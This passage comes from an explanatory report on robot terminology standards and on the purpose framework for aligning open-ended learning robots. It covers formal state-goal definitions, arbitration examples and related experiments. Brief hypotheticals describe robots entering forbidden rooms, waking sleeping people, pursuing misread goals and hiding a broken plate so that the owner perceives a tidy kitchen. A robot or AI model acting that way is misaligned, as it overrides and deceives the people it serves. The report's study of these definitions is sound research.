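Olszewska and colleagues distinguish a goal, which in its main sense is what the operator or another outside party wants, from a task, which is how the robot interprets that goal. If Anna wants a clear counter and her robot interprets this as "move everything to the nearest flat surface", the robot has misunderstood her goal, which many researchers would call misalignment. But a goal in this sense always comes from outside the robot, so a robot that decides for itself to balance spoons has no such goal to compare with Anna's.

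The 2021 standard on autonomous robots separates function from manifested behaviour. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, this lets people systematically compare what a robot is supposed to do with what it actually does. The distinction would help an engineer describe a robot that should carry cups but drops them. It would be less useful to Ben, Anna's lodger, because a robot that enters his room to collect cups is doing what it is supposed to do.

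The ethics standard could describe Ben's complaint. A norm would cover his closed door, the robot's entry would be a norm violation, and Ben would be the "ethical behaviour monitor" who noticed it. But somebody has to add the norm first, and if Anna configures the robot and sees nothing wrong with opening doors, the ontology will contain no violation.

It would be easy to write an axiom for alignment. Let "brings about" link a robot to a state of the world, and "accepts" link a person to a state. Robot r is then aligned with person p if p accepts every state s that r brings about:

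Aligned(r, p) ↔ ∀s [bringsAbout(r, s) → accepts(p, s)]

This has two problems. A robot that does nothing brings about no states, so it would count as aligned with everybody. A committee would also have to define "accepts", which is harder than writing the logic. Gabriel's six targets, from instructions to values, would give it at least six options.

### A meeting in 2020 and an unfinished standard

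By 2020 there were enough robot standards that their definitions conflicted. On 26 October that year, the industrial board of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society held an online meeting about the problem alongside the IROS robotics conference. Schlenoff (2021), in *Summary of the October 2020 Terminology Harmonization Meeting*, says the aim was to start work on a shared document that would map similar terms in different organisations' standards onto each other. The plan was modest, since each organisation could keep its own definitions, and it was probably more realistic than asking them to agree on new ones.

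It is unclear what became of the document. Schlenoff's later IEEE SA overview, which contains the laser example, lists four published robotics standards and seven projects in progress but doesn't mention a mapping document. This is only weak evidence that the work stalled, because such a document would not have to be a standard.

One of the seven projects, P3107, is the most direct attempt to settle the vocabulary of human-robot interaction. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Industry Activities*, it aims to establish a common terminology for a field with "inconsistent and/or conflicting terms and definitions". The planned standard covers service, social, educational, industrial and research robots. IEEE SA authorised the project on 23 September 2021. Its *Standard Terminology for Human-Robot Interaction* still lists the project as active, with no published standard.

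IEEE SA (2025) extended P3107's authorisation to 31 December 2026. IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026), the first version of an agenda for the committee that handles extension requests, listed 42 of them. These included requests for terminology projects on brain-computer interfaces and smart cities, but not for P3107. The group may have asked later, or it may be about to submit its draft. Otherwise the authorisation runs out at the end of this month.

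P3108, a sister project on how to design studies with human participants, seems to be further along. In *Call for Reviewers*, Bagchi (2026) asked in May for people to read a document of 65 to 70 pages, which the group planned to submit this year. Bagchi, who is also an officer of P3107, says volunteers had been writing it for several years. These standards may take so long partly because the volunteers have other jobs.

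If P3107 produces a standard, IEEE SA will take it off the active list unless someone revises it within ten years.

### The vocabulary that caught on

The best-known vocabulary for autonomous machines comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, a standard that defines five levels of driving automation, plus level 0 for cars with none.

| Level | Who drives |
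|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, while the car either steers or controls its speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road |
| 3 | The car, under certain conditions, but the person must take over when asked |
| 4 | The car, under certain conditions, without needing a person to take over |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive |

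SAE avoids the word "autonomous". *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, summarises SAE's reasons from the 2018 edition. Roboticists had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people had started to use it for anything automated. The word also hid how a car may depend on others, for example for a network connection. Outside robotics, autonomy can mean self-government, and even a level 5 car isn't self-governing, because it follows its algorithms and goes where its passenger tells it to.

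The argument from dependence is the weakest of these. Human drivers depend on other people for maps, traffic reports and repairs, and nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. The argument from self-government is stronger, but it would rule out nearly every robot that engineers call autonomous, including delivery robots that choose their own routes.

Regulators quickly adopted SAE's levels. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had published its own scale in 2013 but switched to SAE's in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles. California's testing rules also used SAE's levels, but they called vehicles at levels 3 to 5 "autonomous", a term SAE had rejected.

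As with the autonomy scales for robots, people can misread the levels as a ranking, even though a level 4 shuttle may only run along one campus road. J3016 has a separate term, the operational design domain, for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Giving the domain along with the level avoids the mistake, but people often give only the level.

A harder objection to answer is that a level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it performs. A company can describe a car as level 2, and so leave the driver responsible, even if the car does almost all the driving. In SAE's defence, people can learn from a level who is supposed to be watching the road, which they couldn't learn from a test score. But a regulator who needs to know whether the car is safe still has to test it.

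A third complaint is that people are bad at watching a road for hours and then taking over in seconds. That is a good reason to be wary of level 2 and level 3 cars, but it isn't really a criticism of the vocabulary, which helps critics specify which cars worry them.

A similar scale probably would not work for robots in general, because driving is one activity, whereas a household robot may cook, carry, clean and talk. Richard Grisenthwaite, chief architect at the chip designer Arm, says in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework* that robotics has no single dominant operating domain. Arm has proposed its own framework, which combines levels with a profile of what a robot can do. Arm supplies technology to robot makers, so it would benefit from a larger robot market. Dekra, one of the framework's supporters, sells the kind of independent testing that it says the industry needs.

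### Who uses these vocabularies

There is much less evidence that people use the IEEE ontologies. Most of the worked examples come from the people who wrote the standards. Five researchers, including Olszewska and Gonçalves, co-wrote all three of the papers on ethics, requirements and competing senses of "goal". The coffee-making robots appear in a simulated scene, and the flood robot is an illustration. Houghtaling and colleagues say better validation will have to wait until people develop and deploy applications. None of these papers names a commercial product that follows the standards, but such products may exist, since companies have little reason to advertise which ontology their software uses.

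The technical work needed to use the ethics standard may be a bigger obstacle than its price, since IEEE gives it away. Its axioms are in a logical language called CLIF, but many developers are probably more familiar with the Web Ontology Language (OWL). OWL can't express all of the axioms, so any translation is approximate. Developers also have to add the concepts for their own application before the ontology is useful to them, whereas a car company can use J3016 by picking the number for a level of automation.

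The SAE levels also had users who needed them. A regulator that wants to allow only some cars on the road has to specify which ones. Few people, if any, seem to need a formal definition of "manifested behaviour" as urgently. This compares one success with a few standards that have little visible use, so it can't prove what adoption depends on, but having users who must make decisions with the terms looks more important than having precise definitions.

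Even then, people adopt only what suits them. Devitt and colleagues explain why SAE avoids the word "autonomous" but use it anyway because it is popular. They define it as operating independently or semi-independently under significant uncertainty, and reserve "automation" for predefined tasks in a highly certain environment. A level 5 car in city traffic would therefore be autonomous by their definition, although SAE's standard classes it as automated.

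Safety law can also spread a vocabulary. According to Devitt and colleagues, Australian workplace rules require risk controls "so far as is reasonably practicable", which leads engineers to technical standards for ways to comply. An engineer who consults a standard to satisfy an inspector will probably learn its terms. The same chapter describes how the term "collaborative robot", for a robot that works beside people without a protective fence, is being replaced by "collaborative application". Even a slow, weak arm can hurt somebody if the tool attached to it is dangerous, so engineers have to assess the whole application and not just the robot.

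## How does the purpose framework define autonomy and alignment?

The IEEE ontologies have no concept for agreement between a robot's objectives and a person's. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) made this agreement central to their purpose framework, which borrows much of its vocabulary from psychology. They set out the framework in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, the first version of a paper they later renamed *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*.

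The purpose framework defines alignment with formulas but has no formula for autonomy. In this framework, a robot is autonomous if it learns in an open-ended way. Psychologists use "purpose" for the long-term direction that people find in their own lives, whereas a robot's final purposes come entirely from its designers and users. The robot can still create purposes that serve these. For example, a robot that has to cook might make it a purpose to keep the knives clean.

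### Why learning everything is not enough

Baldassarre and colleagues start from a common way of scoring open-ended learners. In an "intrinsic" phase, the robot explores without any tasks. In an "extrinsic" phase, somebody gives it tasks drawn at random from those that are possible in its surroundings. A good learner chooses its settings θ, such as the weights of its neural network, to maximise

E[R(g)], with g drawn from τ.

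Here g is a goal, τ gives the probability of drawing each goal, and R(g) is how well the robot performs on g. Under this formula, the robot should do as well as possible on average across the goals people may give it later.

Suppose a kitchen allows 100 goals, all equally likely, but the household cares about only five. A robot that has mastered 50 useless goals scores 0.5, while one that has mastered only the five useful goals scores 0.05. This hardly matters in a simple laboratory, where there is so little to learn that the robot will probably pick up whatever the user wants. A real kitchen offers practically endless things to learn, including useless skills such as balancing spoons.

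A designer could fix the score by putting all the probability in τ on the five useful goals, but would have to know which five they are. One can think of a purpose as partial information about τ. If a user tells the robot that she will want it to handle fruit and vegetables, it can practise on those without knowing which dish she will ask for.

The score also leaves out what the robot does while learning. Baldassarre and colleagues worry that an exploring robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. A purpose can therefore also include things the robot must avoid.

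### Humans, robots and domains

The framework has three levels. The human level contains purposes, such as "fruit sorted into different containers", which don't mention any particular kitchen. It also contains human goals, which are what a satisfied purpose would look like to a person in a particular place. The goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

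The robot level has the same two parts, a purpose and a goal. The 2024 paper calls the robot's internal version of a purpose a "desire", but later work, such as *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026), calls it a robot purpose. A robot purpose is a need if the designer built it in, and a mission if the robot learned it in operation. A robot goal is what the robot's sensors would register in a particular place when the purpose is satisfied.

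The third level is the domain, which is a particular environment together with the robot's body. A robot that gets a new gripper is therefore in a new domain, even if it stays in the same kitchen. A state-goal is the set of states in one domain that satisfy a purpose.

| Level | In any domain | In a kitchen with apples, pears, a pot and a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Purpose: fruit sorted into different containers | Human goal: the sight of apples in the pot and pears on the plate, or the reverse |
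| Robot | Mission: the robot's encoding of the same purpose | Robot goal: camera readings that correspond to either arrangement |
| Domain | (none) | State-goal: the arrangements themselves |

A robot can have several kinds of needs. A homeostatic need is to keep the robot working, for example by keeping its battery charged. An epistemic need is for knowledge, such as fruit pictures to train an image classifier. A museum robot might have a social need to engage visitors. Designers can also build in ethical limits as needs.

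Baldassarre and colleagues count an obstacle-avoidance reflex as a need if the robot can't change it through learning. This is much broader than the usual meaning of "need". By the same reasoning, a robot vacuum with a fixed rule to turn left at walls has a need to turn left, though nobody may have wanted that for its own sake.

Missions depend on what the designer built in. A robot can learn what its user wants only if it already has a need or a learning rule that makes it interact with her and store the result. The designer's choices therefore limit how well the robot can serve any user.

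### The formulas

To write down a purpose, someone has to choose the features that describe it. Baldassarre and colleagues call the set of possible descriptions a purpose space, but warn that the name is misleading because the space is not made up of purposes. "Encoding space" is clearer. For the purpose "some apples in a basket on the table", the two dimensions of their encoding space are the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. Three apples in a basket 10 cm from the table would be the point (3, 10).

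Three functions connect this space to the world. An observation function turns a state of the domain into what the person perceives, and an encoding function turns this perception into a point in the encoding space. A utility function then assigns the point a number, for example between 0 and 1. More apples might raise the number, and a greater distance might lower it.

With P as the person's encoding space, and in slightly simplified notation, a human purpose is

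Pᵁ = {p ∈ P : utility(p) ≠ 0}.

A purpose is the set of all descriptions that make some difference to the person. Baldassarre and colleagues allow negative utilities for "avoidance" purposes, which describe what the person doesn't want.

If S is the set of all states of a domain, the human state-goal is

Sₕ = {s ∈ S : encodeₕ(observeₕ(s)) ∈ Pᵁ}.

This is the set of states that fit the purpose once the person has perceived and described them.

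The robot has its own encoding space M, because its sensors and its software may describe the world differently. Its mission is

Mᵁ = {m ∈ M : align(m) ∈ Pᵁ}.

The function "align" matches each of the robot's descriptions with one of the person's. The mission is the set of robot descriptions whose human counterparts belong to the purpose. Each description in the mission has the same utility as its counterpart, so if the person gives three apples a utility of 0.8, the robot's description of three apples also gets 0.8.

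The robot's state-goal follows the same pattern as the human one:

Sᵣ = {s ∈ S : encodeᵣ(observeᵣ(s)) ∈ Mᵁ}.

It contains the states that fit the mission once the robot has sensed and described them.

A need has its own utility function but no "align" function. Nothing in its definition makes it match what anyone wants, so its alignment depends entirely on whether the designer got the need right.

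A mission is by definition the correct translation of a purpose, to the extent that "align" is correct. If a robot misunderstands its user and learns to collect spoons, the formula has no obvious name for what it has learned. Baldassarre and colleagues take the view of an outside observer who can see the person, the robot and the domain. The robot has no access to P, so it can't compute "align" to check its own mission.

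### When two state-goals coincide

The framework's central definition compares the two state-goals. Human and robot have triangular alignment if, in each domain,

Sₕ = Sᵣ.

The person and the robot are two corners of the triangle, and the state-goal they share is the third. The person and the robot don't need to perceive the world in the same way. A person may recognise a full basket by sight and a robot by weight, as long as the same states satisfy the goal for both.

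A robot can share a person's purpose and still fail this test. Suppose the purpose is "rotten fruit is in the bin", and the kitchen contains one apple, which may be rotten at the core. The person can smell a rotten core, but the robot has only a camera, and the apple looks perfect from outside whether or not it is rotten. Both use the same encoding, the number of rotten fruits outside the bin. A count of zero has a utility of 1, and any other count has a utility of 0.

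| State | Core | Place | Owner's count | Robot's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Sound | Bowl | 0 | 0 |
| b | Sound | Bin | 0 | 0 |
| c | Rotten | Bowl | 1 | 0 |
| d | Rotten | Bin | 0 | 0 |

The owner's state-goal is {a, b, d}, and the robot's is {a, b, c, d}. They differ only in state c, where the robot's goal is met even though it leaves a rotten apple in the bowl.

The camera produces only two images, an apple in the bowl (states a and c) and an apple in the bin (states b and d). A designer who decides which images count as success can therefore specify only four state-goals: no states, {a, c}, {b, d} or all four states. None of these is {a, b, d}, so more training with the same camera won't help. The robot needs a better sensor or an action that reveals the apple's core, such as cutting it open.

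The December 2025 version of the paper says it formally defines alignment for several cases and proves necessary and sufficient conditions for it. One simple condition follows from the 2024 definitions if each state always produces the same observation. A designer can find a robot goal that gives triangular alignment in a domain exactly when no two states look the same to the robot but differ in whether they satisfy the purpose. If two such states exist, every robot goal includes both or neither, so it misclassifies one of them. If none exist, the designer can use the observations from all states that satisfy the purpose as the robot goal. Engineers can check this condition before training, though in a real kitchen they could never list all the states.

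Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a robot could still be useful if the two state-goals only partly matched. They suggest developing measures of the overlap, perhaps weighted by utility. Choosing a good measure is hard, as the apple example shows. A simple measure divides the number of states in both goals by the number in at least one. The robot that never finds the rot scores 3/4. A robot that throws every apple away has the state-goal {b, d} and scores only 2/3, although it never leaves a rotten apple in the bowl. Weighting by the owner's utility makes the comparison worse, because state c has a utility of 0 and drops out, which gives the first robot a perfect score.

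An exact match may be too much to expect. Van Lier and colleagues, including Duro and Santucci from the purpose framework, conclude that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. Their reasons mostly concern people: who may choose the values, which values to choose, and what happens when those values change. The apple example adds a limit on sensing, since the camera couldn't see inside the apple even though everyone agreed on the purpose.

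Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a robot is aligned when its behaviour fulfils human expectations. By this definition, a robot that put the same rotten-cored apple in the bowl would be aligned if its owner never expected a camera to detect rotten cores.

### Four sub-problems

Later versions of the paper divide the autonomy-alignment problem into four sub-problems. The first is human-robot alignment in a narrow sense, giving the robot a purpose that matches the person's. The designer can hardwire this purpose as a need, or someone can show the robot examples of satisfied states in a few domains and let it infer the mission. If the examples are apples in a pot and pears on a plate, the robot might infer "each kind of fruit in its own container", but "round fruit in round containers" would also fit.

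The person and the robot can also state the purpose in the same language. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that this may be the only case in which the two encoding spaces coincide. They add that people and robots may still connect the same words to different things. For example, an owner who bakes may call a brown banana ripe, while her robot classifies it as rotten.

The second sub-problem is arbitration, or deciding which purpose to pursue when there are several. The third is grounding, or finding the state-goal that corresponds to an abstract purpose in a particular domain. In the paper's example, a robot detects two apples, two pears and two containers, and imagines how it could rearrange them to satisfy "fruit sorted into different containers". The fourth is competence, the skill to bring those states about. The robot might plan its movements, or use reinforcement learning with a reward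 of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

The division helps an engineer work out which part of the robot to repair, because different faults can look much the same to the owner. Suppose the owner finds a visibly mouldy apple in the fruit bowl or the recycling box. The robot may have learned the wrong mission, for example that only mouldy bread matters. It may have had the right mission but put charging first. It may have mistaken the recycling box for the bin. Or it may have known where the apple should go but been unable to pick up something so soft.

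The four sub-problems overlap somewhat. In the four-state example, the robot had the right mission and the right idea of a bin, but it couldn't tell which states satisfied the mission. That is closest to a grounding failure, but triangular alignment fails as well. "Alignment" in this framework therefore refers both to one of the four sub-problems and to a relation that depends on more than that sub-problem.

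The 2024 paper didn't list competence as a separate difficulty, and it had two further challenges, one about directing a robot's attention and one about teams. A robot with a mission about fruit could point its camera at fruit and containers first, which would help it find goals and practise the relevant movements. In a team, each robot's mission might cover only part of the person's purpose.

Triangular alignment is hard to apply to individual robots in a team. If one robot only has to put the apples in the pot and another only has to put the pears on the plate, neither has the same state-goal as the owner, who wants both. The first robot's goal is met wherever the pears are. But the states that meet both robots' goals are exactly the ones the owner wants, so the definition would have to apply to the team as a whole.

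### One satisfying state or all of them

Even with perfect alignment, people may want different amounts of competence. There are 16 ways to put two apples and two pears into two containers. If "sorted" means that no container holds both kinds of fruit, two of these qualify: apples on the left and pears on the right, or the reverse.

Some users would be happy with either. Baldassarre and colleagues call this an "RL-like" problem, after reinforcement learning. The robot succeeds if

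there is some s in the state-goal with competence(s) > threshold.

Competence could be the probability that the robot reaches s within a fixed time. Other users want the robot to master every satisfying state, because they will decide later which one they need. The paper calls this an "IMOL-like" problem, after intrinsically motivated open-ended learning. The condition becomes

every s in the state-goal has competence(s) > threshold.

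Suppose the robot manages apples-left in 90% of its attempts but apples-right in only 30%, because its arm can't reach the right-hand container well while holding an apple. With a threshold of 80%, it passes the first test and fails the second. The paper also proposes a score for robots to maximise in each problem. The score is the best competence for the first problem, here 0.9, and the average competence for the second, here 0.6.

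This distinction matters for autonomy because a robot that has to master every satisfying state has a reason to keep practising, while one that needs only a single state can stop exploring as soon as it has a reliable method. The robot that keeps practising does so only on things that fall under the purpose. For instance, it might spend the night practising apples-right.

However, an average can hide a near failure. A robot with competences of 1 and 0.2 also scores 0.6, although it is nearly useless to someone who needs the second arrangement. With hundreds of satisfying states, the average might be all that a robot could reasonably improve, but a user would still want to know which states had low competence.

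A more serious problem is that both scores measure success against the robot's own goal, not the person's. The robot with the camera registers success in all four states of the kitchen, so it gets full marks for competence even when it leaves a rotten apple in the bowl. The scores are therefore useful to the owner only if somebody has already checked alignment.

### The robot with a battery and people to visit

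Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration with an imaginary robot in two small grid worlds, each with a person and a battery charger. The robot starts with a social need, an energy need and an empty mission. It gets a social utility of 1 when it shares a square with a smiling person. Its energy utility is zero unless it is at the charger, where the utility is 1 minus its battery level, so a battery at 30% gives a utility of 0.7.

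The robot makes eight trips, four by day and four by night. People smile when it visits by day, but at night they are asleep and visiting them gives no utility. Charging gives a lot of utility when the battery is nearly empty and none when it is full. The robot then reviews these experiences offline and groups them by context, so it learns that visiting gives utility by day and charging gives utility when the battery is low.

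The user then adds a purpose, "visit humans during the day". Each daytime visit now gives a mission utility of 1 on top of the social utility. The robot still gets no penalty for visiting sleeping people, because the user has only said what she wants. So she adds "do not visit humans at night", with a utility of −10 for each violation, and "recharge at night", with a utility of at most 1. If the robot wakes somebody up and then recharges, its mission utility is −10 + 1 = −9. Charging during the day still has no penalty, and the paper suggests she might later have to add a rule against it.

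People could plausibly discover what they forgot to say in this way. The example also shows a weakness of adding utilities together. If the robot totals them over a night, ten recharges worth 1 each make up for waking one person. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a hard hierarchy as an alternative. The robot must fully satisfy its safety and ethical purposes before any others influence it, so no amount of charging would justify a night visit.

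A softer method gives each purpose a priority and multiplies it by the utility. Baldassarre and colleagues keep the two numbers separate because utilities rank the outcomes within one purpose, such as two apples in the basket against three, while priorities rank purposes against each other and can change with the situation. A robot might give safety a higher priority when children or animals are around, without changing what it counts as safe.

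Suppose visiting has a priority of 10 and charging has a priority of 2, and the robot picks whichever has the larger product. It charges only if

2 × utility(charging) > 10 × utility(visiting),

so the utility of charging must be more than 5 times that of visiting. If the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5, it must be more than 2.5 times as large.

Halving a priority might change nothing in this scenario. A daytime visit has a utility of 1 for the mission, and charging can never have a utility above 1. The robot would therefore choose visiting over charging at both settings, and would keep visiting people until its battery died. For it to choose charging at 20% battery, where charging has a utility of 0.8, the priority of visiting would have to be below 1.6.

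The change would matter if some visits were worth less. Suppose a visit to somebody the robot saw ten minutes ago has a utility of 0.1. With priorities of 10 and 2, the robot would charge instead if its battery was below 50%, and with priorities of 5 and 2, it would charge below 75%. Predicting when the robot will charge therefore requires knowing the utilities as well as the priorities, and whoever chose the utilities probably wasn't thinking about how visits would compare with charging.

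The priorities also leave open how the robot turns them into a decision. Baldassarre and colleagues mention a softmax rule, which picks purposes at random but favours those with higher priorities. In its simplest form, the chance of choosing purpose i is

e^(priorityᵢ) / (e^(priority₁) + e^(priority₂) + …).

Under softmax, the robot would choose charging about once in 3,000 decisions with priorities of 10 and 2, but about once in 56 with priorities of 5 and 1. Softmax depends on the difference between the priorities. The product rule depends on their ratio, which is 5 to 1 in both cases, so it would treat them identically. A user who moved her settings from one robot to another could therefore get quite different behaviour.

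The priorities also don't determine how far ahead the robot looks. If the charger is three rooms away, a robot that compares only the next two rewards may set off too late to reach it. A planner that counted the visits the robot would miss with a flat battery might send it to charge early, even with priorities of 10 and 2.

The framework's definition oddly excludes a full battery from the energy need, because a full battery has a utility of zero. The state-goal is to touch the charger with a battery that isn't full. If the robot adds up its utility over many trips, it gets more utility by wasting energy, for instance by driving in circles between charges. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues avoid this by using drives, numbers that express how urgent a purpose is. A drive is zero only when the robot has satisfied the purpose, and rises as the robot gets further from satisfying it, so the robot tries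 to reach a full battery.

### Testing the definitions

The scenario's odd battery is easy to fix, but the general definitions also have problems, most clearly in how they handle probability. Baldassarre and colleagues say that an observation function takes a state and returns a probability for each possible observation, which is sensible because real sensors are noisy. But their definition of a state-goal depends on whether the function's output belongs to a set of observations, and a list of probabilities isn't an observation. Their diagram of the formalism leaves the probabilities out, and the definitions work if one follows the diagram and assumes that sensors always give the same observation for the same state.

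Repairing the definition for noisy sensors requires an extra choice. If the apple robot has a smell sensor that detects a rotten core 80% of the time and wrongly reports one in a sound apple 10% of the time, it registers success with probability 0.9 in state a, 0.2 in state c, and 1 in states b and d, where the apple is already in the bin. A state could then count as part of the robot's state-goal if this probability reaches a chosen cut-off.

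With a cut-off of 0.5, the robot's state-goal is {a, b, d}, the same as the owner's, so the robot has triangular alignment. With a cut-off of 0.95 it is {b, d}, and with 0.1 it is all four states. Whether this robot is aligned therefore depends on the cut-off, which the 2024 definitions don't include. Even with a cut-off of 0.5, a robot that counts as aligned will leave one in five rotten apples in the bowl if it sniffs only once.

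Negative utilities cause a different problem, because a purpose includes every description with a nonzero utility, good or bad. Suppose the owner dislikes rotten apples so much that she gives "one rotten fruit outside the bin" a utility of −1 instead of 0. State c then becomes part of her purpose, and her state-goal grows to all four states. The robot that can't detect rot has the same state-goal, so it counts as aligned.

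Keeping wanted and unwanted outcomes in separate purposes solves this. The owner would have one purpose for an empty count and an avoidance purpose for rotten fruit in the bowl. For the avoidance purpose, her state-goal would be {c} and the robot's would be empty, so the two would correctly count as mismatched under the definition. Baldassarre and colleagues describe avoidance purposes as a separate type, but their formula still allows a user to combine wanted and unwanted outcomes in one purpose. The name "state-goal" also doesn't suit a set of states the robot is supposed to avoid.

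The conditions for competence contain a smaller error. As printed, they require a state's description to lie in the encoding space P. Every description lies in P, so this requirement excludes nothing. Presumably, the description should lie in the purpose Pᵁ.

A deeper objection is that the definition of the human state-goal depends on what the person perceives. If a robot hides a broken plate at the back of a cupboard and the owner perceives only a tidy kitchen, that state belongs to her state-goal, and a robot that treated the broken plate as a failure would be misaligned. Baldassarre and colleagues note that observations could be more abstract than perceptions, so one might define the state-goal by what the owner would observe after a full inspection. That would bring it closer to Gabriel's informed preferences, but somebody would have to decide how thorough the inspection should be.

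The framework also takes only end states as objectives. Anna's robot ended its morning with eight clean cups in the kitchen. If it had closed Ben's door behind it, the flat would have looked the same as if Ben had carried the two cups out himself. Under its definitions, these two mornings are equivalent, though Ben could tell them apart. Baldassarre and colleagues note that reward functions commonly assign value to whole sequences of states and actions, while utility functions usually assign it to single states, and they base purposes on utility.

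A common workaround is to put the history into the state. A designer could add a feature that records whether the robot has opened Ben's door today, and the two mornings would then end in different states. But the designer has to think of the feature beforehand, and each added true-or-false feature doubles the number of possible states.

The definition of a state-goal also leaves out timing. "Fruit sorted into different containers" has to be true when the robot finishes, but "do not interrupt people while they are talking", one of the paper's examples, has to hold the whole time. The framework would represent both as sets of states, without specifying whether the robot should reach the set once, stay in it, or never leave it even briefly on the way to something else.

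## Has the purpose framework been tested or adopted?

The paper that proposes the purpose framework illustrates it with imagined scenarios, such as a robot that divides its time between visiting people and charging its battery. Several of the researchers who proposed the framework have also run experiments with open-ended learners, including one in which a person gave the robot a purpose. None of the experiments tests the whole framework.

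### A robot told to learn about blue objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) ran the most direct test in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*. They examined whether giving a robot a purpose could stop it from spreading its practice thinly over everything within reach.

Their simulated robot arm stands on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A person says "learn to manipulate blue objects". The software transcribes the sentence, an object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks the relevant objects from the list. The arm then starts practising near one of them.

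The robot's reward has three equally weighted parts. The first is for novelty and is higher when several models predict different outcomes for the same action. The second is 1 when the gripper is within 15 cm of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when the object is at least 5 cm above its starting height.

Cartoni and colleagues compared this robot with two open-ended learners that had no purpose. LEXA explores only for novelty. ALAN, its successor, tries to change its surroundings and starts near objects. ALAN's code isn't available, so they wrote their own version. After practice, they tested all the robots on 24 goals, each given as an image: 6 arm postures, 2 reaching goals, 8 pushing goals and 8 pick-and-place goals. The goals with cubes used only the blue and green cubes.

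The robot with a purpose outperformed the other two systems on the cube it had been told about. It also learned to pick up that cube and put it in a box, which the other two had not begun to learn. It lost some performance on the other cube, and the posture results were similar for all three. Cartoni and colleagues chart these results without stating the success rates. They trained LEXA nine times and the other systems only three times each.

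The usual score for open-ended learning averages over all goals, so the loss on the other cube would lower the robot's score, but it wouldn't matter to a user who cared only about blue objects.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the purpose. The robot earned a reward for lifting the relevant cube, which is a large part of picking it up, and neither rival had that reward. A fairer rival would have earned the same rewards for all three cubes. However, the researchers also trained robots with a green purpose. These differed from the blue ones only in which cube earned the rewards, so the instruction does seem to have steered what the robots learned. The robots also improved at pushing, which earned no reward of its own.

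The purpose was easy, since "blue" leaves a language model little to interpret. The robot was also not forbidden from doing anything, as the red cube was only a distraction and touching it carried no penalty. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can use its freedom on things a person cares about, but not whether it can respect a limit while doing so.

In a 2025 conference paper, *Purpose-Driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli, Romero and colleagues also studied how outside guidance can bias open-ended learning. Van Lier and colleagues cite it when they argue that open-ended learning could help robots respond to people's underspecified requests.

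### A real arm with no purpose

In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) tested H-GRAIL, a control system that discovers its own goals, on a physical UR5e robot arm, but they gave the robot no human purpose. H-GRAIL first decides whether to look for new goals or get better at known ones. It then chooses a goal, works out which sub-goals have to come first, and moves the arm. When it practises, it favours goals on which its competence is improving fastest.

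The robot treats a visible change, such as a button lighting up or a cylinder disappearing into the gripper, as a possible goal. It could discover six goals in all: pressing an orange, a green or a blue button, grabbing a red cylinder, and putting the cylinder in a square or a round box. Some goals depended on others. Halfway through each run, the researchers removed the orange button and added a new round box, so one goal became impossible and another became available.

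Romero and colleagues compared H-GRAIL with two simpler versions of itself. One found new goals only by chance. The other could decide to explore, but couldn't choose a promising situation to explore from. Over ten runs, H-GRAIL found and learned the goals faster than either, and adapted better to the change. Its advantage was clearest in finding the two box goals, which require the robot to grab the cylinder first. They too present their scores only as charts.

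A run lasted 1,500 epochs, each with up to 8 trials of up to 70 movements, for a maximum of 840,000 movements. At one movement per second, that would take nearly ten days, so presumably most trials ended early or some of the training ran in simulation.

| Sub-problem | Cartoni and colleagues | Romero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human-robot alignment | A language model turns a spoken purpose into a list of objects | Not tested, because nobody states a purpose |
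| Arbitration | Fixed, equal weights for novelty and the two purpose rewards | The robot alternates between exploring and practising, but no human purpose competes with these |
| Grounding | The robot identifies relevant objects, but researchers supply the test goals | Not tested, because there is no purpose to ground |
| Competence | Reaching, pushing and placing cubes | Pressing buttons and moving a cylinder |

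H-GRAIL's success is evidence for a way of learning skills, but only indirect evidence for the purpose framework. If its user had wanted the cylinder left alone, H-GRAIL would have had no way to take that into account. H-GRAIL also predates the framework. *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (2022) describes a test of H-GRAIL in which a Baxter robot learned to reach for buttons. The framework seems to draw on this line of research. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, the April 2025 version of the paper by Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, cites H-GRAIL's predecessor for the goal-based approach behind its formulas.

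### PILLAR-Robots

The EU project PILLAR-Robots, which ran from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2026, aimed to carry out a larger test, according to ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots*. Duro coordinated it. The robot maker PAL Robotics, which took part, lists seven partners in four countries and funding of 5 million on its *PILLAR-Robots* page.

The project's official description, CORDIS's *Robots that can "think" autonomously in purposeful ways for real-life scenarios*, promises robots that determine their own goals while fulfilling the wishes of designers and users. CORDIS is the European Commission's database of research results. The partners planned demonstrations in three fields:

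- agriculture and food
- "edutainment", which mixes education and entertainment
- industrial and retail settings without a fixed layout

They aimed for technology readiness level 5 on a nine-level scale. At that level, a technology is validated in a realistic environment but is still well short of a finished product. PAL Robotics contributed its TIAGo and TIAGo++ robots.

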